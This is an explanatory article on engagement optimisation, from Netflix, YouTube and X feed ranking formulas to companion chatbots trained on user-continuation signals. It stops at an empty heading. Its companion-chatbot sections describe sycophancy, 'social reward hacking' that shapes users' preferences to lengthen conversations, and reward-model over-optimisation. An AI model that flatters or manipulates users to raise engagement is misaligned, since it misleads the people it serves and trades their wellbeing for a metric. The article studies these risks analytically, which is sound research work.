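# Engagement optimisation, from recommender systems to AI companions

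## What engagement optimisation is and how it can part from wellbeing

Engagement optimisation means tuning a digital product so that people click, watch and reply more, stay longer and return sooner. Social media and video companies do it mainly through recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos each person sees. Developers of companion chatbots, programs that converse with a user as a friend or partner would, have begun to optimise for similar measures. People disagree about whether the practice leaves users worse off, partly because they use "engagement" and "wellbeing" to mean several different things.

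### Signals, tests and scores

A recommender system selects items from a larger stock to suit each user, as on the Netflix home page. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) reported that the page then held about 40 rows of up to 75 videos each, and that recommendations influenced about 80% of the hours members streamed. When a system arranges posts or videos in a single ordered stream, that stream is called a feed.

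Engagement is what users observably do with a product, and an engagement signal is one such behaviour as the company logs it, such as letting the next episode start. Some signals are explicit feedback, in which a person states an opinion, for example by giving a film four stars. Others are implicit feedback, in which the company infers an opinion from behaviour, for example when the same person turns the film off after ten minutes. The two can conflict. MacRumors (2017) reported that some Netflix subscribers gave documentaries five stars and silly films three, but then watched the silly films more often.

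A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of what they want, as when a school that wants pupils to learn tries to raise exam marks. Companies usually check whether a change has affected their proxy with an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions of a product on live users. Netflix once compared two lists of titles similar to the series *House of Cards*. The list that looked more relevant to most people did worse than one that gave more weight to popularity. Netflix ran such tests for two to six months and judged them by hours streamed and retention, the share of members who stayed. Retention changes slowly. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt calculated that if half of members stay, a test needs roughly two million people in each group to detect a difference of a tenth of a percentage point. Viewing time responds faster and correlates strongly with retention, so it became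 a working target.

With chatbots, a reward model scores the replies, and those scores supply the target for the chatbot's training. Some chatbots show users two drafts of an answer and ask which is better. Developers collect many such choices and fit scores to them, commonly with the formula P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)/β)), where a larger β means noisier choices. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the fitted model as an imperfect proxy for what users prefer, since it rests on limited data. A developer can also fit a reward model to behaviour that users didn't intend as feedback, such as whether they sent another message.

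### From stars to minutes

Netflix began by predicting the star ratings its members would give. When it sent DVDs by post, a rating was the main sign that a member had watched a disc, and the company ran a public competition to improve its predictions. Streaming also let it record what people watched, at what hour, where they stopped, and which recommendations they ignored. In 2017 it replaced stars with a thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* reported that ratings activity had tripled in tests, but the match score that now appeared beside each title came from viewing behaviour.

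In 2011 YouTube's engineers used machine learning to maximise clicks, and according to Business Insider, views surged while users grew frustrated. YouTube later gave the example of someone looking for Wimbledon highlights who clicks on video after video and finds fans in their bedrooms talking about the match. In 2012 the company added watch time to its recommendations, and views immediately fell by 20%. In a post explaining the change, YouTube treated longer viewing as a sign that viewers were happier, and noted that it also brought video creators more revenue. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube used such measures as targets when setting staff pay as well as when building software.

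YouTube then partly returned to using viewers' stated opinions. It concluded that people regretted some of the hours they spent watching, and began surveying viewers, asking them to rate videos from one to five stars. Only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime", and a model predicts the ratings of viewers who did not fill in the survey. The weight given to each signal now varies with the setting. A YouTube director told PPC Land that time spent may matter more on a television, and a like or dislike more on a phone.

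A business funded by advertising wants minutes and return visits because more time on the service means more advertisements seen and more behaviour from which to target the next ones. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, add that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. Subscriptions weaken this incentive less than one might expect. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt argued that a service people can easily cancel earns most by giving them the most value, but they still steered by viewing time, and by that measure a member who regrets the hours but keeps paying looks like a success. Companion apps have the same incentive. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, cites an estimate that fewer than 5% of users across the category pay for a subscription, which leaves a large free audience for advertising to fund.

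### Three meanings of drift

The complaint that engagement "drifts" from wellbeing can mean three things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

To say that engagement parts from wellbeing may mean only that the two were never the same. Moehring and colleagues borrow the analogy of a party host who sees a guest eat a whole bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest had hoped to eat better. The host has mistaken an impulse for a reflective preference, which is what a person endorses on consideration, but has not pressed the guest to eat. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) argues that this mistake is systematic, because fast emotional reactions are more frequent and more alike across people than considered judgements, and so easier to predict. Engagement is therefore an imperfect proxy for wellbeing even before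 anyone optimises for it. The problem need not be serious, since people do, on the whole, watch more of what they like.

Over-optimisation is a different problem, in which a system pursues a proxy so far that the thing it stood for stops improving or gets worse. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Goodhart's law is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". On YouTube, for example, a click is a fair sign of interest until the system rewards clicks and so promotes videos with exaggerated thumbnails.

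How much harm comes from optimising an imperfect measure depends on the measure's errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the measure as M = G + ξ, the true goal plus an error. If goal and error both follow bell curves, the correlation between M and G among the items with the highest M fades towards zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. If very large errors are common enough (a "heavy tail"), the top of the ranking fills with items that are there because of their errors, and the correlation can turn negative. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. By their rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors, if the overall correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49% can be counterproductive, and choosing the top 1% safely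 requires a correlation of 0.99995. A feed selects far more strictly than that, picking a handful of items from millions.

That analysis mostly assumes that the error is independent of the goal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption. They find that dependence changes little when the goal and the error both have light tails, but over-optimisation can still occur when the error has a heavy tail. Whether engagement data have such heavy tails is an empirical question. Small trials may not answer it, because a proxy can look sound under weak optimisation and fail only under strong optimisation, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out.

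Measurements of reward models show the same pattern. Aouad and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Gao and others in which a large model stood in for human judges. As training moved a chatbot further from its starting point, its true score first rose, roughly with the square root of the distance, and then fell. In their own analysis, Aouad and colleagues find that the distance a developer can safely go grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, so doubling the distance requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

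In the remaining case, the proxy may stay accurate while the person changes. A preference shift is a change in what a user wants, caused by the system serving them. For example, someone might open an app for long cooking lessons and, after a year of autoplay, want thirty-second clips, so that the app now satisfies them better than ever. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, explain why a system trained on long-run engagement has an incentive to cause such shifts. Some tastes are easier to serve, because more material exists for them or because strong tastes produce more activity than mild ones. Ordinary engagement metrics cannot detect the change, so a system that completely replaced a user's preferences would score well as long as the user stayed engaged. Many shifts are welcome, as when a recommendation leads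 someone to a new interest. Carroll and colleagues noted that nobody had yet measured how often unwelcome shifts occur in practice.

Better surveys help with an imperfect proxy, and stopping optimisation earlier helps with over-optimisation. Neither helps much with a preference shift, because users may sincerely approve of what changed them.

### What counts as wellbeing

Wellbeing here means how a person's life or mood is going, as measured on specified scales. Researchers often use four measures. Momentary affect is how someone feels now, and researchers often ask about it several times a day. Life satisfaction is a person's judgement of their life as a whole. Loneliness scales measure how connected or isolated a person feels. Endorsed use of time is a narrower measure of whether people think, looking back, that an item or session was worth their time. YouTube's star survey is a commercial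 version of this measure.

Different measures of wellbeing can give different results. An evening of videos may lift someone's mood and still seem a waste to them the next day. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) connects such cases to an old distinction between hedonic wellbeing, which is about pleasure, and eudaimonic wellbeing, which is about meaning and growth and which the paper ties to the psychological needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness to others. The timing of measurement matters as much as the choice of scale, because a study of a single conversation can't show whether the benefits build up. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes an experiment in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness on each day of a week, but the relief did not build up from session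 to session.

Whether a product leaves someone worse off also depends on what it is compared with. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) compares it with both a world without the product and a world with a more responsibly designed one. A chatbot could leave a lonely person better off than having no chatbot, but still harm them compared with a more responsibly designed one.

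### Companions as partners in conversation

A companion chatbot is a chatbot built or used for a continuing personal relationship rather than a task. The relationship may be a friendship, mentorship, family tie or romance, according to *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026). Knox and colleagues count any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended, so a general assistant such as ChatGPT qualifies when someone turns to it for company. Statutes in California and New York use their own definitions. Products built for companionship typically combine a language model with a fixed persona, stored memories and humanlike features such as typing indicators and pauses. Nearly three-quarters of American teenagers have tried a companion chatbot, according to a survey De Freitas cites.

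A feed selects among items that other people made, whereas a companion generates each reply for one user, draws on earlier conversations, and is itself the object of attachment. People may grow fond of a video maker or keep up with friends through a feed, but Kirk and colleagues observe that most do not feel close to the recommender, however much data it holds on them. People treat a technology as a social partner only if it gives social cues and appears to be the source of the message, rather than a channel like a phone or a feed. Memory gives the exchange continuity and makes the partner hard to replace. De Freitas reports a study in which users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked their assistant below every human relationship. Such attachment can bring comfort, but it can also become emotional dependence,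 a reliance that causes distress at separation or crowds out other support.

All three kinds of drift take a different form with chatbots. A long conversation is at least as ambiguous a signal as a long viewing session, because people talk at length both when they are content and when they are desperate. Over-optimisation can go further, because a chatbot can produce whatever sentence scores best, while a feed can promote only what exists. A chatbot may also shift users' preferences more easily if they care about its approval. Kirk and colleagues call the combined danger "social reward hacking", in which an AI system uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that raise short-term measures, such as conversation length, at the expense of long-term wellbeing.

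In chatbots, the leading example of engagement diverging from wellbeing is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. For example, someone describes a plan to quit work and live on savings that will last two months, and the chatbot praises their courage. Training on user approval can produce this without anyone intending it, because people tend to rate agreement highly. Unlike a feed, which can surround people with posts that share their opinions, a chatbot replies directly to what they say.

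### What different evidence can show

Formal models and simulations can prove that a mechanism is possible, and under which assumptions, but not that it operates in a real app. Logs of real use do not record what people would have done with different recommendations. For that reason, when Netflix screened new algorithms against its logs, the results predicted live tests less well than it wanted. In surveys of heavy users, a correlation between loneliness and strong attachment to a chatbot does not establish which caused which, because loneliness often comes first.

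Random assignment deals with that problem, but what an experiment tests depends on its design. Asking people to quit an app compares their lives with and without it, while changing how the app ranks posts compares one design with another, which is closer to testing optimisation itself. Companies run such experiments constantly, but mostly to measure engagement and retention. Moehring and colleagues note that outside researchers lack both the data and the means to test other designs in realistic settings. Research on AI companions is newer. De Freitas singles out a four-week randomised trial and a twelve-month panel study as the strongest work on whether companions displace human company, but neither had a comparison group that went without AI.

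In an audit, researchers pose as users or collect a system's outputs. This shows what a product does under set conditions, but seldom how its users fare afterwards. Company and court documents can establish what a firm measured, rewarded and knew, but the public sees only a selection of them, released by press offices or through lawsuits.

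## How feeds are ranked, from published code and engineering papers

Large services usually build a feed in stages. Fast, rough methods cut millions of posts down to a few thousand, a slower model predicts how one user would react to each of those, and a formula ranks them using the predictions. The best-documented case is X, formerly Twitter. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) describes it as the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code. Twitter first did so in March 2023, and X released the code of a rebuilt system in January 2026. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised a new release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). An update followed in May, and a much larger release in August included the numerical settings.

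### One request through "For You"

"For You" is the default feed on X. X (2026) described how it works in notes to the May version of the code. When someone opens the app, the server fetches the list of accounts they follow and their recent activity, such as likes, replies and shares. It then gathers candidate posts from two components. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies the ones from followed accounts. Phoenix searches everyone else's posts for ones that might suit the user.

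The search uses a two-tower model, a pair of neural networks. The user tower turns a user's history into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the other tower turns each post into an embedding of the same length. Training moves users' embeddings closer to those of posts they engaged with. The system scores how well a user and a post match by taking the dot product of their embeddings, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. With embeddings of only two numbers, a user at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 with a post at (0.8, 0.2) and 0.18 with a post at (0.1, 0.9). Real embeddings are much longer. Even a miniature version of Phoenix that X released in May uses 256 numbers.

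The two towers work separately until that last multiplication, so X can calculate post embeddings in advance and search a huge number of them quickly. But the model compresses everything about a user into one list of numbers before it considers any particular post, which makes it accurate enough to pick a few thousand candidates but too crude to rank them.

Before ranking, the server adds details to each post, such as its text, author and video length. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, the user's own posts, and anything from accounts or with words the user has blocked or muted.

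A second part of Phoenix ranks what remains. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model that Musk's company xAI had released. It uses the user's history and the candidate posts to estimate how likely the user is to take each of a list of actions on each post. According to helloai's *x just open sourced its algorithm*, the 2023 system relied on hundreds of features that engineers had designed by hand. X has removed them all, and the transformer learns from behaviour what is relevant. It can therefore learn that a user responds to quarrels or kittens without anyone at X deciding that these should count.

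Transformers work through "attention", in which the calculation for one item draws on information from other items. X blocks attention between candidate posts, so each post's predictions depend on the user's history and the post itself, but not on the other posts in the batch. X can therefore store scores and reuse them. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walkthrough of the August code, found that X keeps up to 750 scored candidates for three minutes. Someone who refreshes the feed within that time may get posts from the same pool.

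Because the model scores each post in isolation, its scores also can't account for similarities between candidates. X deals with repetition after scoring. In the August code, the first post by an author keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third 43.75%. The multiplier is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^k, where k is the number of posts by that author already placed. X also multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, and does the same to replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. If an author the user follows has three original posts that each score 1.0, their final scores are 1.0, 0.625 and 0.4375. A stranger's post that scores 0.6 drops to 0.45 and ranks third, ahead of the author's last post.

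Another step weighs the scores of the top 150 or so posts against how similar the posts are to one another. The server then selects 50, runs final checks for spam, violence and deleted posts, and shows about 35, with advertisements in between.

### The scoring formula

The order rests on one line of arithmetic:

score = Σ weight × P(action)

For each action, X multiplies the predicted probability that this user will take it by a fixed weight, and adds up the results to get the post's score. The May version listed fifteen actions. Eleven raise the score: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking on the post, clicking on the author's profile, watching a video, enlarging a photo, sharing, following the author, and lingering on the post ("dwelling"). The other four lower it: choosing "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author, and reporting the post.

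The January and May releases left out the weights, so outsiders could see that replies and likes both counted but not which counted more. X added the working weights on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). Foreground Digital, a marketing agency, tabulated them in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026). Copying a post's link had a weight of 20. Replying, quoting and sending the post by direct message had 5 each, following the author 4, reposting 1 and liking 0.5. Blocking had −31.2, "not interested" −43.2, muting −58.8 and reporting −234. Each predicted second of dwell time added 0.004, so 25 predicted seconds of reading would count as much as a 20% chance of a like.

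Each of these weights multiplies a prediction about one viewer, not a count of what earlier viewers did. The trade press misread them as points per action. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, wrote that a copied link was worth 40 times as much as a like, and others calculated that one report cancels 468 likes. According to a comment in the code, the weights also allow for how often people take each action. If a typical user has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of copying its link, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the link adds 0.02. Working out which behaviour has most influence on the feed therefore requires the predictions as well as the weights.

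### A worked example

Suppose two posts compete for the same place in a feed. Post A is a photograph of a friend's new puppy. Post B says that people who own dogs in cities are selfish. The probabilities in this table are invented, but the weights are the ones Twitter published in 2023 and X published in August 2026.

| Predicted action | Weight, 2023 | Weight, August 2026 | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
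| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% | 4% |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | 2% | 1% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | 1% | 6% |
| Report | −369 | −234 | 0% | 0.1% |
| **Score with 2023 weights** | | | **0.255** | **0.471** |
| **Score with August 2026 weights** | | | **0.170** | **0.096** |

With the 2023 weights, post B scores much higher than post A, although the user is five times as likely to like post A and might report post B. Post B's 6% chance of a reply contributes 0.81, more than everything else in the table combined. Twitter also gave a weight of 75 to a reply that the post's author then engaged with. If post B's author were expected to answer one reply in six, that would add 0.75 and more than double the post's score.

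The 2023 figures come from landian.news' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* and *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, except for the report weight, which helloai gave as roughly −369. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, gave a reply the value of 27 retweets instead of 13.5. The difference may come from using an older list, since landian.news describes its list as a revision, or from confusing retweets with likes.

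With the August 2026 weights, the puppy post scores higher. Only the weights, which the company chose, have changed. The result reverses if the author and the viewer follow each other, because X adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts, making it 20. Post A then scores 0.32 and post B 0.996.

The formula counts every reply the same, whether the person is congratulating a friend, correcting a mistake or starting a fight. Its negative weights lower the score in some hostile cases, but only when a user is likely to press a negative-feedback button as well as argue. Facebook also gave comments more weight in 2018, to encourage conversation between friends.

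X has continued to adjust the formula. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the code from early December 2026, found that the weight on "not interested" had moved in steps from −43.2 to −55.72, and that a like now counted for 0.708. X had also begun to check for labels on posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. A post labelled as fishing for replies gets no credit for predicted replies, so post B would have a negative score if it were labelled. It might not be, since it provokes replies without asking for them. Mick could not confirm that the penalty was in force, because the last switch is not in the public code.

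### Short video and watch time

On TikTok, Instagram Reels or the Chinese app Kuaishou, a video starts playing as soon as it appears, without a click. For every video, the app records how many seconds the viewer watched, whether they reached the end, whether they played it again, and how quickly they swiped it away. Likes and comments still count, but most views produce neither.

Smith (2021), in the New York Times article *How TikTok Reads Your Mind*, described an internal document with a simplified version of TikTok's ranking formula: P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play). E(playtime) is the expected viewing time, and each V is a value set by the company.

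*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes how YouTube adapted a model designed to predict clicks so that it could rank videos by expected watch time. In training, a video that someone clicked on counts in proportion to the seconds they watched, and a video they ignored counts once. The odds that the model learns are then close to the expected watch time per showing. If YouTube shows a video 100 times and two people click and watch for 300 seconds each, the odds are 600/98, or about 6.1, and the true average is 6 seconds. A video with a misleading thumbnail might get five times as many clicks in 100 showings but rank lower, because ten clicks of 20 seconds each give odds of 200/90, or about 2.2.

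Watch time depends on a video's length as well as the viewer's interest. Someone who gives up on a ten-minute video after one minute has watched for longer than someone who enjoys all of a 15-second clip. Ranking by seconds watched therefore favours long videos, while ranking by the share completed favours short ones. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) describes a remedy tested at Kuaishou. The researchers grouped videos of similar length and predicted where a viewing's watch time would rank within its group, for example in the top tenth. A high score then means that the viewer is expected to stay unusually long for a video of that length.

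This makes watch time a better measure of attention, but attention doesn't reliably show value. A viewer who cannot look away from footage of a car crash leaves the same record as one absorbed in a piano lesson. Skips are ambiguous too, since people swipe past things they like when they are in a hurry or have seen them before. None of these signals requires a deliberate act, which fits Lerman's argument that platforms learn fast reactions more easily than considered judgements.

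### Generative recommenders

Since 2024, several companies have rebuilt their recommenders to work more like language models. These generative recommenders learn to predict the next event in a user's history, as a language model learns to predict the next word in a text.

Meta's version uses a design called HSTU (Hierarchical Sequential Transduction Units), which Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*. Older ranking models relied on thousands of summary statistics, such as how many cooking videos a user had liked that month. HSTU instead uses the history itself, as a sequence that alternates between each video and what the user did in response. It ranks videos by predicting the user's next action and retrieves them by predicting the next video. In a standard transformer, the attention weights add up to one, which hides the difference between a user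 who has liked one gardening video and a user who has liked fifty. HSTU drops that constraint to preserve information about how strong an interest is.

In a live test, HSTU improved the main engagement measure by 12.4% over the system it replaced. Its largest version had 1.5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Quality kept improving with computing power over a thousandfold range, much as it does in language models. A company that can predict engagement better by spending more on computing has a strong reason to do so. Whether users benefit still depends on what the company trains the model to predict.

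Kuaishou went further and replaced the separate stages of retrieval and ranking with a single model, OneRec (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Kuaishou gives each video a short series of codes, starting with a broad cluster and narrowing down, so that similar videos have similar codes. The model takes in a user's history and produces the codes for five to ten videos at once, so it can account for how the videos go together, unlike X's system, which scores each post in isolation.

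OneRec is trained with methods also used for chatbots. The model first learns to imitate good sessions, which Deng and colleagues define as those in which the user watched at least five videos, stayed for long enough in total, and did something such as liking or sharing. Next, the model produces several batches of videos for the same user, and a reward model scores them. Direct preference optimisation, originally developed for language models, then makes the best batch more probable and the worst one less so. In a live test, watch time rose by 1.6%.

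Training against a reward model brings the risk of over-optimisation to OneRec too, although it can still recommend only videos that somebody has made.

### Training for the next visit

The scoring formula covers only the user's predicted response to the post being ranked. But a feed that maximises engagement with each post may tire or annoy people, so that they don't come back. Reinforcement learning can optimise for a longer period. The system makes a series of choices and learns a policy, a rule for choosing, that maximises the total reward r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Only the next click matters when γ is 0, but as γ approaches 1, a choice that loses a click now can still increase the total if it leads to many more later.

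Live experiments with untested policies are risky, so companies train mostly on logs, which reflect what an older system showed. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes how YouTube corrected for this by reweighting the logged data. If the new policy would recommend a video three times as often as the old one did, each logged viewing of that video counts roughly three times in training. Such corrections are unreliable for videos the old system hardly ever showed.

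*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Kuaishou that directly targets retention by trying to minimise the time between the end of one session and the start of the next. For each request, the system chooses the weights in the scoring formula rather than individual videos, so it might emphasise watch time for one person and comments for another.

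Return visits are hard to optimise for because people come back for many reasons unrelated to the last session, habits differ greatly between people, and the result may take days to arrive. Cai and colleagues therefore compared each user's actual return time with a prediction, trained separate policies for frequent and occasional users, and added immediate engagement signals as extra rewards. They reported steady gains in retention and daily users, and Kuaishou adopted the method.

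Retention is probably a better proxy for value than clicks, because tricks that people resent reduce it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review that grew out of a workshop with industry and academic experts, found that adding measures of quality to a ranking can raise retention further. But people also return to things they wish they could give up. A system that learns over weeks has time to change people's habits as well as cater to them, which is the incentive to shift preferences that Carroll and colleagues identified.

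### Signals of value beyond engagement

Companies can learn what users think of a post in several ways besides tracking what users do with it. One is to survey some users and train a model to predict how everyone else would answer, as YouTube does for its "valued watchtime". The prediction can then be added to the scoring formula like any other, as a weight times the probability that this user would give the video four or five stars.

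*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes how YouTube combined the two kinds of signal. The system predicted engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. Engineers tuned the weights between them by hand. "Satisfaction" is a loose label here, since it includes likes, which X counts as an ordinary engagement signal.

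Facebook announced in 2019 that it was asking users which links were worth their time and which friends they felt closest to. It then looked for behaviour that correlated with the answers, such as appearing in the same photographs. In January 2026 Meta's engineers described a similar approach for Facebook Reels, using a model trained on viewers' answers about how well a video matched their interests. They reported that fewer than half of the videos their earlier rules had marked as matching a viewer's interests did so in the viewer's judgement.

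A company that uses a survey model still infers the opinions of the great majority of its users from their behaviour. Survey answers improve that inference, but they can't help much with a person who is unhappy but behaves just like satisfied users. The wording of the survey also matters. People can give different answers to "Does this match your interests?" and "Was this worth your time?" about the same video, and neither question covers the whole two-hour session in which they watched it along with about three hundred others.

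Buttons such as "not interested" are a more direct signal of what a user wants, but most people seldom press them, and pressing them may achieve little. *Does This Button Work?*, a Mozilla study (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), used data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension that added a button to YouTube for rejecting a video. The researchers randomly varied which of YouTube's own controls the button activated, and for one group it did nothing. Compared with that group, "don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations and "not interested" only 11%. YouTube objected that it designed the controls not to block whole topics or points of view.

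Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders* that retrieval models mainly learn to predict what users will engage with, so a rejection may drop out of the training data. The researchers added a training penalty for giving a high probability to an item the user has rejected, and live tests on a large service supported the change.

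A company can also use judgements from people other than the user. YouTube pays evaluators to assess whether videos on subjects such as news and health are trustworthy, following public guidelines, and trains models to extend their ratings to other videos. This protects viewers from some falsehoods they would happily watch, but the ratings don't measure whether watching an accurate video late at night is good for the viewer.

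According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X's August code reserves slot 12 in the feed for an occasional survey. Foreground Digital's list of weights has no entry for survey answers.

### What published code can and cannot prove

Code is good evidence of what a company has decided to reward. X's August release shows that the formula gives a predicted reply ten times the weight of a predicted like and has no weight for wellbeing. It also contradicts some popular beliefs, such as that the formula subtracts a fixed amount for every report. The release includes options that X had built but left switched off. Mick found one that applies a 70% cut to strangers' posts with unusually many reposts per like, a pattern X calls "negativity".

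Outsiders can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quoted X's head of product, Keith Coleman, as saying that outsiders could now run the ranker themselves. Several readers replied that this would not reveal whether the live system had the same settings. The weights do change, sometimes within weeks.

The larger gap is in what the models have learned. *What's missing* (2026) lists omissions from the August release, including the trained numbers of the live Phoenix model, the advertising auction, and how X assembles a user's history. X also withheld the tools that use Grok to detect rule-breaking posts, saying that publication would help people evade them, according to Global Dating Insights' *X opens more of its ranking algorithm code to the public*. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm.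 What does it tell us?* noted of the 2023 release that two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than the same algorithm trained on different data. In the worked example, the published weights did not show how likely anyone was to reply to post B, so the probabilities had to be invented.

A complete copy of X, with all its data, would predict what users do but would not show whether they felt better or worse afterwards. Evidence of a feed's effects has to come from users. 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026) reported on a study of the real feeds of 715 Americans, which found that X tends to promote posts that make people angry and that replies make those posts more visible. An experiment described by Graham randomly assigned 4,965 X users to one of two feeds and found that the ranked feed moved political opinions in a conservative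 direction.

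## How companion chatbots are trained on user behaviour

Predictions of user behaviour, which recommender systems use to order a feed, can also change what a chatbot writes. Developers have traditionally trained general assistants on the judgements of paid annotators who compare pairs of replies. Some companion developers now supplement or replace these comparisons with records of what users did after a reply.

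Companion platforms rarely disclose what they reward in training, according to *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of how companion apps respond to vulnerable users. The fullest accounts come from Meta and from Chai Research, a start-up with a popular companion app. Other companies may train their chatbots differently.

### From a logged conversation to a training target

Suppose two people tell a chatbot that they had an awful day at work. One gets the reply "That sounds exhausting. What happened?" and writes three sentences back. The other gets "I'm sorry to hear that" and closes the app. The developer's software labels the first reply 1 and the second 0, without anyone judging either reply. From millions of such labels, a reward model learns to estimate how likely a proposed reply is to be labelled 1, given the conversation so far.

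Developers use the reward model's scores in several ways. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot drafts N replies and the user sees only the one with the highest score. In rejection sampling, the chatbot drafts replies in advance, and the developer trains it to imitate the highest-scoring ones. Reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. It can change the chatbot's behaviour much more than picking the best of a few drafts, because it can lead to replies the chatbot would hardly ever have written before, including some that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

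Labels based on whether the user replied are crude, because a missing reply is recorded as a failure whatever the reason for it. Someone who stops writing may be bored, but they may also have fallen asleep, or feel better and have gone to phone a friend.

### Chai's reward models

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai, whose users talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, trained its chatbots on user behaviour at an early stage. The researchers further trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on novels because ordinary conversational data had made it bland. They then built reward models from "pseudo-labels", which stand in for human ratings.

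One pseudo-label marked the last few replies in a conversation as unengaging and all earlier ones as engaging. Another marked a reply as bad if the user pressed the button to generate a different one. The researchers also tried star ratings, but 84% of rated replies received the maximum four stars, and a reward model trained to predict four-star ratings barely lengthened conversations.

The chatbot drafted four replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. Drafting sixteen instead of four made conversations about 14% longer, but took four times as much computing, and each second of added delay shortened conversations by about 3%. Chai gained more from extra data than from a bigger reward model. Ten times as many training examples added about 11 percentage points to the improvement in conversation length, while ten times as many parameters added 5. Apps with many users can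 collect more of this data, which gives them an advantage that rivals can't easily buy.

Chai first tested each reward model for about twelve hours, measuring the number of messages a user sent per session. It then ran the most promising ones for thirty days on groups of at least 10,000 new users. The paper's summary reports conversations up to 70% longer, which "translates to" a rise in retention of more than 30%. But in the thirty-day comparison of different labels, longer conversations and higher retention did not go together:

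| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users would otherwise have returned on day 30, a 30% increase means that 13% did. The label that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. Avoiding replies that users disliked brought back twice as many additional users as keeping them talking did, although it hardly lengthened their sessions.

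In a later paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), Chai researchers Lu, Liu and colleagues tried choosing at random among three small models for each reply. The mixture beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 on retention and time spent. They acknowledged that retention might not match what really matters, but their alternative was average time spent per visiting user. They assumed that people stay longer in better conversations, and did not test whether the time benefited users.

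According to Latent Space, a technology podcast and newsletter, Chai has also cut its test cycle from three or four weeks to three or four hours and now deploys more than a hundred models a week. A test that short can't measure whether users return the next month or how they are doing.

### The same chatbot with different signals

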